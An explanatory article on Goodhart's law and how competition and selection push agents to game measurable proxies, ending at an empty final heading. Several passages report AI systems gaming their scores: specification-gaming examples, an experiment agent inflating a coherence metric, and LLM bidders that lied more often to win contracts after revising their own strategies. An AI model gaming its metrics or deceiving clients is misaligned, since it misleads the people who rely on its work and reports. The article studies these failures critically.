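# Goodhart's law among competing agents: how rivalry over measurable proxies produces strategies nobody intended

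## Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it or uses it for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Researchers have since applied the idea to schools, policing and the training of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that work considers one agent and one measure. But several agents often pursue the same kind of measure at once, as firms do with profit and candidates do with votes, and their rivalry can produce strategies nobody intended.

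On some electricity grids, producers compete in a "smart market", in which a computer program sets output and prices by criteria that the producers know. The operators want cheap, dependable power, and the market was built to reward producers for supplying it well. But producers want revenue, and they can also increase it by taking power lines or plants offline for maintenance when doing so moves the computed prices in their favour. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) recounts how the American energy company Enron did this legally.

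### Terms

The *goal* (G in formulas) is what a designer, a principal or society wants to bring about. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The *proxy* (M), also called a metric or score, is the measurable quantity used in place of the goal to reward or select agents. On the electricity grid, the goal is cheap, dependable power and the proxy is revenue at the computed price.

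*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models Goodhart's law using a system that can be in many states s. Each state has a true value G(s) and a score M(s). The regulator, the paper's term for whoever sets the proxy, does not know G well enough to act on it, so it admits only states whose score reaches a threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

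Raising c is one way of raising the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly choice, learning or selection pushes agents towards higher values of the proxy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, quantify this pressure for AI systems that learn by trial and reward. In one of their two methods, the agent earns a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its actions random. The pressure is e^(−α), so it approaches 1 as the bonus shrinks and the agent pursues only its reward. Selection can exert optimisation pressure even if nobody wants a high score, as when a threshold discards low scorers among agents that never change their behaviour.

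*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna has collected a long list of examples, and Manheim repeats several. A program that had to return a sorted list returned an empty one, which counts as sorted. Another program deleted the file that held the correct output, and a robot that had to move an item on a table moved the table instead.

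Such behaviour also occurs outside toy problems. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments to improve a system for sorting material into a hierarchy of groups. The system was scored on the coherence of its groups. The agent found that it could raise coherence by allowing more groups, since small groups are nearly always coherent, and the groups at the deepest levels shrank to a single member each. The engineers capped the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs totalling more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. The engineers concluded that the criteria conflicted and that further tuning would not have helped. The agent treated its score as the definition of success, and nothing in the case suggests that it intended to deceive.

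### Three versions of the law

Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), discusses British monetary policy after the authorities adopted a new approach called "competition and credit control" in 1971. Goodhart calls the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Manheim and Garrabrant quote the original formulation of the law, which is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". This is a claim about relationships in data. The collapse can happen once an authority starts to steer by a pattern it had previously only watched, even if nobody cheats and no target is set.

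Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, and arguably first, as Manheim and Garrabrant note. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, the vote counts had a poor reputation despite elaborate safeguards, while the census was widely trusted even though it had few. He attributed the difference to how the figures were used, since jobs and money had always depended on the votes, and until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to items on that test.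 The scores lost their meaning and the teaching got worse, which illustrates both the corruption of the indicator and the distortion of the process it was meant to monitor.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's account of how audit spread through British universities. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the wording to Keith Hoskin and credits Strathern with making it popular.

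The popular version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it makes a stronger claim because it drops his qualification that a regularity will "tend" to collapse. It also omits the second half of Campbell's law, about damage to the activity itself. This matters for competition because rivals who reorganise their work around a number harm everybody the work was supposed to serve, whereas a spoiled number alone is a nuisance to those who read it.

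### Four mechanisms

None of these sentences explains how a proxy fails. Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms, which he and Manheim then worked out in more detail.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise and affects every inexact proxy to some degree. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus a random error, M = G + error. Selecting the highest scores then selects for high error as well as high G. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average half of any candidate's lead in score is error. Choosing the top scorers still beats choosing at random, but the gap between score and true worth grows as the threshold rises. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the taxonomy, uses basketball as its example. Height helps, but a coach who picks by height alone will pass over better players who are shorter.

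*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among people of ordinary build, taller people make better basketball players. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. At his height the relationship has reversed, which is a different problem from noise in the proxy. Extremal failure can happen because the observer fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or because the world works differently beyond some boundary.

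*Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on the proxy without acting on whatever tied it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives an example from training chatbots against a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, the reward model may learn to favour length, and a chatbot trained against it will produce longer answers that are no better. Even an optimiser that understands the system perfectly may cause this failure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who sites windmills using a sound model of wind speeds, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and make the model wrong. The crudest variety is setting the score by hand, as when a teacher in charge of the measure alters the grades.

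*Adversarial* failure involves an agent with its own goal. In the standard story, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The bounty created the motive to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version in which the regulator offers no reward. The agent knows that the regulator will later keep only cases with high scores, and that high scores will contain a lot of error. It therefore arranges beforehand for the outcome to suit it wherever the error is large. The agent's interests may appear unrelated to the measure across the whole population, but the two are correlated among the cases the regulator keeps, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal.

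Only adversarial failure needs a second agent. Regressional, extremal and causal failure can all happen to a single optimiser in an otherwise passive world. But the adversarial category is an odd member of the list, because it is defined by who acts and not by how the relationship breaks. The second agent still has to work through one of the other three mechanisms: the cobra breeder exploits a causal gap between dead snakes and safer streets, and Enron exploited one between computed prices and the real cost of supply. It is therefore quite possible for one incident to be both causal and adversarial. (Manheim's later paper adds failures among several agents that each have a proxy of their own.)

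It can also be hard to tell what counts as a second agent. Gao and colleagues call even a single model in training "adversarial" if it actively manipulates the proxy that scores it. They judged the models of 2022 too weak to do this and warned that their numerical results might not hold for stronger ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe another way a second agent can arise. A system with a large aim may create a part that pursues only a subgoal, such as making money. Because that part has a different goal from the whole, it may propose plans that appear only to make money but would wreck everything else to make more. A firm creates a milder version of this split when it gives a department its own target.

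### Three faults that look alike

When an AI system behaves badly while its score rises, the proxy may be bad, the system may have learned something other than the proxy, or it may have followed its instructions. These causes can be hard to distinguish by behaviour alone, and their remedies differ.

The sorting agent did what the coherence score rewarded, but the score was a bad proxy because it did not capture what makes a hierarchy usable. Researchers call this misspecification, or outer misalignment. A more skilful agent makes the problem worse because it finds the loophole sooner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that more reliable optimisation can reinforce a defect in the criterion.

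By contrast, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a system that learned the wrong thing from a sound objective. An image classifier was trained to label insects correctly, using photographs in which nearly every insect sat on a leaf. It came to associate foliage with insects, and it may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. This fault is called misgeneralisation or inner misalignment. Better data would help the classifier, whereas more data of the same kind would not have helped the hierarchy. A deployed system can have both faults at once, and Maier and colleagues argue that real systems always do to some extent, because training data are finite, models have limited capacity and the search for the best model stops early.

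Suppose an owner instructs an agent to maximise profit, and the agent does so by a method that harms customers. The agent has understood and followed the instruction. Whether Goodhart's law applies depends on whose goal G represents. If the owner wants only profit, the score is the owner's goal and there is no gap between them. If the owner wanted profit within the law but didn't say so, the instruction was a misspecified proxy for the owner's goal. Society tolerates the pursuit of profit because it usually brings cheaper and better goods, so for society profit is a proxy whatever the owner thinks, and it failed here because customers were harmed.

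When an agent ordered to maximise profit harms its customers, the result is good evidence about the order and the market that rewards obeying it, but much weaker evidence that the agent has acquired an aim of its own. A useful check is to add the missing constraint and rerun the experiment. If the agent then behaves well, it lacked an instruction, but if it looks for a way around the constraint, it has a deeper problem. None of this excuses the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that an unsafe course of action does not become safe because an agent carries it out consistently.

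### When a proxy stays useful

Goodhart's law does not hold for every measure. Suppose that the score M and the goal G are on the same scale and never differ by more than ε in any state an agent could reach. Let s be the state with the highest score and t the state that is best for the goal. Then G(s) ≥ M(s) − ε, because the error is at most ε. M(s) is at least M(t), because s has the highest score, and M(t) is at least G(t) − ε. Therefore G(s) ≥ G(t) − 2ε, so an agent that maximises the score falls at most 2ε short of the best achievable value of the goal.

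The assumption is hard to justify because a designer typically knows only that the error is small on the cases somebody has tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly distinguishes this from a bound on the error for every policy open to the agent. Optimisation tends to lead the agent towards cases nobody has tested.

Where no such bound exists, Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four possible outcomes. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and examine what happens among states whose score exceeds m as m grows without limit.

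| Case | Link between proxy and goal among top scorers | Average value of the goal among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The benign case occurs, for example, when the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed. If the goal's variance is twice the discrepancy's, the goal averages about two thirds of m among states that score above a very high m, so stricter selection keeps raising that average. Within that group, however, the exact score barely predicts which state serves the goal best. A designer could still use this proxy to choose a shortlist, but it would be a poor way to rank the finalists.

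In the strong case, selecting harder on the proxy lowers the average value of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large discrepancies between proxy and goal occur mainly where the goal is low, as if the worst salespeople padded their figures the most. The top scores then belong almost entirely to the padders, and the average value of the goal falls towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" a little differently in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), to mean a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores. Which case a proxy falls into depends largely on how common very large errors are compared with very large values of the goal.

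Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually harms the true reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross and trees of branching choices. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at varying distances from it. They then trained agents on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", which is fair, although the percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled. In practice, designers do not draw proxies at random, and optimisers search much larger spaces.

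Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because a milder outcome requires narrow conditions, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim seems sounder. The first is a judgement about what errors look like in systems where nobody has measured them, and counting failures in grid worlds can neither confirm nor refute it. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversaries to future work. In their model, the discrepancy follows a fixed distribution and no rival is trying to enlarge it.

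## What competition adds to the pressure on a proxy

The only garage in a district can fail a car for dirty exhaust and still expect the owner back for the repair. If a second garage opens across the road, the owner may take the car there and stay a customer for years. The test is the same, and the first garage may care about clean air as much as before, but its income now depends on how it compares with its neighbour, so it loses business by being strict.

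In a *contest*, an agent's reward depends on its score relative to its rivals' scores. An agent that inflates its score therefore takes part of everyone else's reward, even if their work is as good as ever. The others may then start gaming the measure to recover what they lost. Manheim includes cases in which agents share a goal and still try to outscore each other.

### The multitask model

Economists first worked out how a measure redirects effort in the case of a single employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. If a school pays teachers by test results, they may drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and writing. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

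In the simplest version of the model, an agent divides its time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the strain of the work depends only on the total time. Any bonus on the measured task, however small, then leads the agent to spend all its time there. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can easily check whether a building contractor is punctual but not whether he is careful. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the client asks, so the contractor still works for a flat fee.

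When the tasks compete for attention less completely, some bonus may be worthwhile. Its best size depends on

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises. The subtracted term is the value of the work that the bonus displaces. If that work is valuable enough, the expression falls below zero and the employer should not pay a bonus at all. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger one.

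An employer in this model can cut a harmful bonus, but employers who compete for staff have less freedom to do so. In *Bonus Culture*, Benabou and Tirole (2016) model firms that bid for talented workers with performance pay. The bidding raises bonuses, which shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. A single dominant employer also distorts pay by keeping incentives too weak, but the losses from competition can be larger. Welfare in their model first rises with competition and then falls.

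### Two rivals and a score they can inflate

Rivalry among the agents themselves can have a similar effect, even if nobody offers them a bonus. Suppose n agents each have one unit of effort. Agent i spends q_i of it on quality, which is the goal, and the rest, s_i = 1 − q_i, on gaming. A unit of quality adds one point to the agent's score and a unit of gaming adds k points, where k is greater than 1. The score is therefore m_i = q_i + ks_i. The agents divide a prize V, such as the total revenue of a market, in proportion to their scores. Each also cares somewhat about good work, which is worth λ to it per unit of quality. Agent i's payoff is

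V × m_i/(m_1 + … + m_n) + λq_i

Now let agent i move a little effort from quality to gaming. Its score rises by k − 1 for each unit moved. If S is the sum of all the scores, a small rise in m_i increases the agent's share of the prize at the rate (S − m_i)/S². When every agent has the same score m, S equals nm and the rate becomes (n − 1)/(n²m). The gain from moving effort to gaming is therefore

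V(k − 1)(n − 1)/(n²m)

per unit, against a cost of λ.

In this example, k = 1.5, V = 4 and λ = 0.3. For a lone agent, n − 1 is zero and so is the gain. The agent receives the whole prize whatever its score, so it spends all its effort on quality and ends with 4.3.

For two agents, the gain is 0.5/m. The common score m is 1 if neither games and 1.5 if both put all their effort into gaming, so the gain falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 as they game more. It never falls as low as the cost of 0.3, and both game fully. These are the payoffs to one of the two agents:

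| | Rival does not game | Rival games fully |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not game | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Agent games fully | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Full gaming earns an agent 0.1 more whatever its rival does. But when both agents do it, each still gets half the prize and ends with 2.0 instead of 2.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. Scores rise by half while quality falls to zero, so a regulator who watched only the scores would see an improvement.

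If the agents care a little more about quality, with λ = 0.4, the gain of 0.5/m equals the loss when m is 1.25. Each agent then puts half its effort into gaming and ends with 2.2 instead of 2.4. Gaming stops only when λ reaches 0.5.

The lone agent doesn't game the proxy here because its reward does not depend on its score. If it were rewarded for each point, it would also game once the reward per point exceeded λ/(k − 1), which is 0.6 when λ is 0.3. The workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglect their unmeasured tasks even without rivals. Gaming therefore doesn't require competition, but competition can attach a reward to points that previously earned none.

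### Why the number of rivals is a poor guide

The *marginal stake* is how much more of the resource an agent gains from a small rise in its own score. In the example it is V(n − 1)/(n²m). Gaming starts if the marginal stake exceeds 0.6 while every agent is still honest. It takes over completely if the stake at that point is at least 0.9. The second threshold is higher because the stake shrinks as scores rise. The table keeps k at 1.5 and λ at 0.3, and compares a fixed prize with one that grows with the number of agents.

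| Agents | Stake before gaming, prize of 4 in total | Share of effort spent gaming | Stake before gaming, prize of 2 per agent | Share of effort spent gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 96% | 1.33 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 50% | 1.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 13% | 1.60 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0% | 1.67 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0% | 1.80 | 100% |

Ten agents who share a prize of 4 do not game the proxy, because an extra point earns each of them too little. When the prize is 20, they game it fully, and each ends with 2.0 instead of 2.3, as the two rivals did. Counting competitors would miss this difference in competitive pressure, because there are ten in both cases.

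The stake can also change while the prize and the number of rivals stay the same. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) describes hypothetical firms that have room to treat their workers well because their customers do not watch prices closely. If AI tools made it easy to find the lowest price, the firms would lose many more sales for each extra penny they charged, and some would cut what they spent on staff. The same reasoning applies to anything that makes comparison easier, including changes that customers welcome.

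Evidence from real garages supports this emphasis on the stake, though it does not fully fit the worked example. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. A facility could not compete on the price of the test, but it could win years of repair work by passing a car that should have failed. Facilities with more local rivals passed more cars. Each additional rival, up to the sixth, added to this effect, but by less than the one before.

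The worked example, with a fixed number of cars to share, would predict the opposite when there are more than two facilities. The difference probably lies in how customers move. A driver whose car fails either stays or leaves, rather than spreading the lost business across the market in proportion to scores, and having more alternatives nearby makes leaving easier. Bennett and colleagues found that facilities with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed, which is close to a direct measure of the marginal stake. The formula for the stake therefore depends on how the market divides its rewards, and the version above is only one case.

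The study is observational, and competitive districts may differ from others in other ways. But Bennett and colleagues could check for gaming by comparing cars that took different tests. Cars built before 1996 had to take a tailpipe test, which mechanics can manipulate with temporary adjustments or by testing a different car. From 2004 the state tested newer cars through their onboard computers, which are harder to fool. Competition increased leniency significantly more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Gaming would explain that pattern more readily than cleaner cars in competitive districts would.

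### Where the example is too simple

The example fixes the prize, the total effort and the rule for sharing the prize. It also doesn't let agents spend effort on seizing the prize directly. Such effort can be wasteful even when no one manipulates the scores.

Suppose first that the winner takes all and that tied agents split the prize. Two honest agents with equal scores each expect 2. If one of them games very slightly, it collects the full 4, so the marginal stake at a tie has no upper limit. Both end up gaming fully for any λ below 2. Even the ten agents who share a prize of 4 now game, because each receives 0.4 when all of them game, and an agent that returned to honest work would get only 0.3 from quality.

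A single prize does not always have this effect, however. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) uses the example of Bitcoin mining, where a miner's chance of winning the next reward is proportional to their computing power. To a miner who cares only about average winnings, this is the same as receiving a proportional share. A winner-take-all contest is so severe because even a tiny lead is certain to win.

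In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) consider contestants who choose between creative effort, which the organiser wants and which depends on ability, and mechanistic effort, such as trying one standard setting after another, which AI tools make easy. Contestants can also work harder overall. The paper defines performance manipulation as doing more mechanistic work in a contest than the same person would do alone, but no more creative work. Only contestants of low ability do this, and steeper prizes reduce the number who do, which seems to contradict the conclusion about single prizes.

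The results differ because mechanistic effort has diminishing returns in their model, while gaming in the worked example always adds k points per unit of effort. A steep prize makes a weak contestant aim for a higher score, and once the easy mechanistic gains run out, reaching that score takes less effort with some creative work. Total effort is not fixed in the model, so rivals don't cause anyone to do less creative work. The contestants who "manipulate" did no creative work when alone either. The harm in the worked example comes from a fixed budget of effort, which is realistic for a fully occupied teacher but less so for a contestant who can work longer hours.

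Qiu and colleagues' advice to steepen prizes also covers only changes that leave the prize gap between every pair of neighbouring ranks at least as large as before. Giving the runners-up's prizes to the winner shrinks some of the gaps, so their theorem does not establish whether that would help. For their data, they used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts submitted to 28 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger coders used more creative techniques than weaker ones and about as many mechanistic techniques, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort. Because every script came from a contest, the data cannot show what competition caused.

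When an agent needs only a fixed score to survive, extra points bring it nothing, so it has no reason to game beyond that score. If an agent in the worked example needs a score of 1.2 to stay in business, it must put 0.4 of its effort into gaming, and it loses 0.12 by doing so when λ is 0.3. It will accept that loss if survival is worth more. A threshold that depends on rank is harder to meet because it rises as the other agents raise their scores.

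Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated agents under a threshold of this kind. They care about the goal as well as the proxy, and they dislike falling below the threshold more than they enjoy rising above it. Braganza defines the intensity of competition as the fraction of agents who fall below the threshold, regardless of how many agents compete. At an intensity of 0.9, only the top tenth are safe. Many agents worked just hard enough to clear the threshold. When few agents were at risk, those whose methods served the goal worked harder to keep up and contributed a great deal to it. When nine in ten were at risk, such agents often gave up, even the talented ones, because the threshold was out of reach. These results come from a simulation with chosen settings. In its main version, agents adjust only how hard they work, while the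 direction of their work changes from one generation to the next.

The calculation also assumes that agents reach equilibrium, the point at which nobody gains by changing course alone. Two identical agents need very little learning to get there. If they start from honest work with λ = 0.4 and take turns choosing the best reply to each other, the first to move puts 47% of its effort into gaming, the other replies with almost exactly 50%, and they hardly move again. Ghosh and Goldberg prove that such turn-taking leads identical agents quickly to equilibrium in the standard contest, in which scores have no ceiling. If agents have different costs, turn-taking may never settle, even if there are only two of them. But Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) show in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that such agents do converge if they adjust more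 smoothly, or if each responds to its rivals' average past behaviour. The failure to settle therefore seems to come more from abrupt switching than from rivalry.

Agents may also get better at gaming, which raises k in the example. Ten agents who share a prize of 4 have no reason to game at k = 1.5, but they start once k exceeds about 1.83, even if the prize and the number of rivals stay the same. Qiu and colleagues describe an extreme version in which AI makes mechanistic work so productive that everyone relies on it, and scores no longer show who is able.

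Reputation and repeated dealings give agents a reason not to game the proxy. When the two agents with λ = 0.3 keep meeting and can see each other's choices, an agent that games gains 0.1 in that round but loses 0.3 in every later round if its rival responds by gaming from then on. Holding back is then worthwhile for any agent that values a payoff in the next round at more than a quarter of the same payoff now. With many agents, or when nobody can see who is gaming, the threat of retaliation is much weaker.

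The effect of a reputation depends on who awards it. New York garages known among drivers for leniency gained customers, because drivers wanted their cars to pass inspection. New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were the most lenient when they faced competition. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less when rivals moved in.

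## How selection favours high scorers without anyone intending it

*Selection* occurs when high-scoring agents or strategies grow and low-scoring ones disappear, whether or not any agent changes its behaviour. For example, if strict garages lose customers and close while lenient ones open branches, a district's vehicle inspections become more lenient on average even though no garage has lowered its standards.

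### Copying high scorers

Suppose that a population contains honest agents, who score 1.0, and gaming agents, who score 1.1. Gaming agents make up 1% of the population at first. In each generation, agents leave copies in proportion to their scores. The copies might be branches, trainees or imitators. If x is the gaming agents' share now, their share in the next generation is

1.1x/(1 + 0.1x)

where the denominator is the population's average score. The ratio of gaming to honest agents therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so the two types are equally common when 1.1^t = 99, which takes t = ln 99/ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. Growth looks slow at first. After 25 generations, nine agents in ten are still honest, but after 71 only one in ten is.

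Such a change could lower quality, as the earlier example of two rivals shows. There, a unit of gaming added 1.5 points and a unit of quality added one, so an agent that spends a fifth of its effort on gaming scores 1.1 and produces 0.8 units of quality. As this type replaces agents that do no gaming, the average score rises by a tenth while average quality falls by a fifth. A new variant that spends two fifths of its effort on gaming scores 1.2 and can then grow from 1% to half of the population in about 53 generations. If more extreme variants keep appearing, the population can drift to full gaming without any agent choosing that outcome.

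In that example, agents didn't game the measure if they cared enough about quality, or if ten of them shared a small prize. Neither condition stops selection here. An agent that hates gaming stays honest but leaves fewer copies than those that game. The number of rivals doesn't matter either, because growth depends only on how an agent's score compares with the average.

The calculation assumes that copies are faithful and that the scoring rule stays the same for dozens of generations. If a generation lasts five years, 48 of them take 240 years, and somebody will probably change the rule before then. Software can go through 48 generations in days. Chance also matters. If each gaming agent leaves a random number of copies that averages 1.1 and follows the Poisson distribution (a standard model of random counts), a single gaming agent has about an 18% chance of founding a line that lasts, so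 gaming will probably have to arise several times before it spreads.

### Laboratories that never cheat

Scientists often compete for jobs on the number of papers they have published, which is a proxy for their contribution to knowledge. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that this competition spreads poor methods even among scientists who are trying to do good work. Research methods meet the three conditions for natural selection because they vary, they affect who gets a job, and students learn them from their supervisors. A field can therefore become careless without anyone choosing to be, because careless laboratories train more of the next generation.

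"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" simulates laboratories that test hypotheses and publish results. More effort gives a laboratory fewer false positives but slows its output. Laboratories also differ in statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect, and in how often they repeat earlier studies instead of testing something new. Old laboratories close, and new ones inherit the methods of those that published most, with small random changes. Nobody in the model cheats or plans a career, yet effort falls over the generations and a growing share of the published findings is false.

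Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. The programmer did not look at the original code until the new version was running. Most results matched, but the original code contained an error that prevented how often a laboratory repeated studies from affecting its success. With the error corrected, repeat studies rose to nearly 100% of all work before declining again. Careless repeat studies were more rewarding than careful new research, but once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research became more rewarding still, because a new positive finding earned more credit. Repeating studies, which is supposed to catch false findings, gave laboratories another quick way to publish and helped drive effort down.

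By the end, a laboratory that tested a false hypothesis had a 67% chance of a positive result, with power fixed at 80%. Suppose that one tested hypothesis in ten is true. About 36% of positive results would then be false at the conventional false positive rate of 5%, compared with about 88% at a rate of 67%.

The real-world evidence is less clear. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the decades, although methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. Studies with low power are cheap, so a laboratory can run many of them and publish whichever produce positive results. But the record would look the same if scientists had deliberately chosen cheap studies to further their careers.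 Power also stayed flat, whereas the simulation produces a decline. Smaldino and McElreath call the empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

The simulation also assumes that journals rarely publish negative results. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) considers that assumption reasonable for its time but notes that practice has begun to change. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, which removes much of the advantage of a false positive.

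Agents' own motives can also slow selection. In the replicator example, honest agents always score 1.0, but if they worked a tenth harder they would score 1.1 and keep their share of the population. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) combines inherited practices with individual decisions in one simulation. Selection alone would push practices entirely towards the proxy, but an agent's own wish to serve the goal can limit this shift. This depends on agents having effort to spare and, as in Braganza's earlier simulation, on a survival threshold they can still reach.

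### Bidding agents that rewrite their own instructions

A single agent can imitate selection by keeping whatever wins and discarding the rest. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents do this in a simulated market for contracts. Two agents bid for a job, and a client chooses between them after reading only what they say. Each agent also has a private profile of its true costs, skills and limits. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants.

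The bidders ran on six language models from 2025. After a session, an agent read the transcript and the outcome, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own strategy. In the neutral version, the instructions for this step did not mention honesty or deception. Another model, GPT-4o, played the client and also served as auditor, checking each statement against the speaker's private profile. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96% of the time and largely agreed about which turns were deceptive.

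The table gives the results for agents that had no explicit permission to deceive.

| Model | Contracts won before revision | Contracts won after | Turns with a falsehood before | Turns with a falsehood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
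| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models won more often and deceived more often after the revision. But even before it, between 84% and 94% of their sessions contained at least one falsehood. The experiment therefore shows competition strengthening a habit the agents already had, which is less striking than the "spontaneous emergence" of deception that Ying and colleagues report.

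The "before" figures are also hard to interpret. They match the results of a setting in which each bidder speaks only once per session, so the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of deceptive sessions. Yet for Qwen, 52% of turns and 88% of sessions were deceptive. The two bidders' win rates in that setting also add up to far less than 100%, although the client was instructed to name a winner. Ying and colleagues do not explain either discrepancy, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

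They also describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. That would require a population in which strategies compete over many generations. Here, each agent revised its strategy once, after a single session, and no honest newcomers challenged a population of deceivers.

A smaller test, with three models and ten scenarios, compared different kinds of guidance for agents that were all allowed to deceive. Some were advised to win by being the best option and not to lie, while others were encouraged to deceive. Gemini won every contract after the honest advice, so an agent could win without being encouraged to lie. However, the agents given this advice still made false statements in roughly 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than agents without guidance, at over five compared with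 just under four. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the extra rhetoric that honesty requires, but they define the measure as counting only deceptive claims. No agent in the experiment competed honestly, so it cannot establish whether honesty would have lost.

Strategies that agents had developed when encouraged to deceive also worked well in new scenarios. When Ying and colleagues moved strategies from one scenario to nine others, deceptive versions of Qwen and Gemini won every time. Qwen's honesty-guided version won 67% of the time, compared with 11% to 22% for agents that had not revised their strategies. Deception plausibly transfers easily because a false promise to meet the deadline works in any scenario where the client cannot check it. No client in this market could check a claim or remember who had broken a promise, and the study does not test what would happen if they could.

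### Picking the best of many

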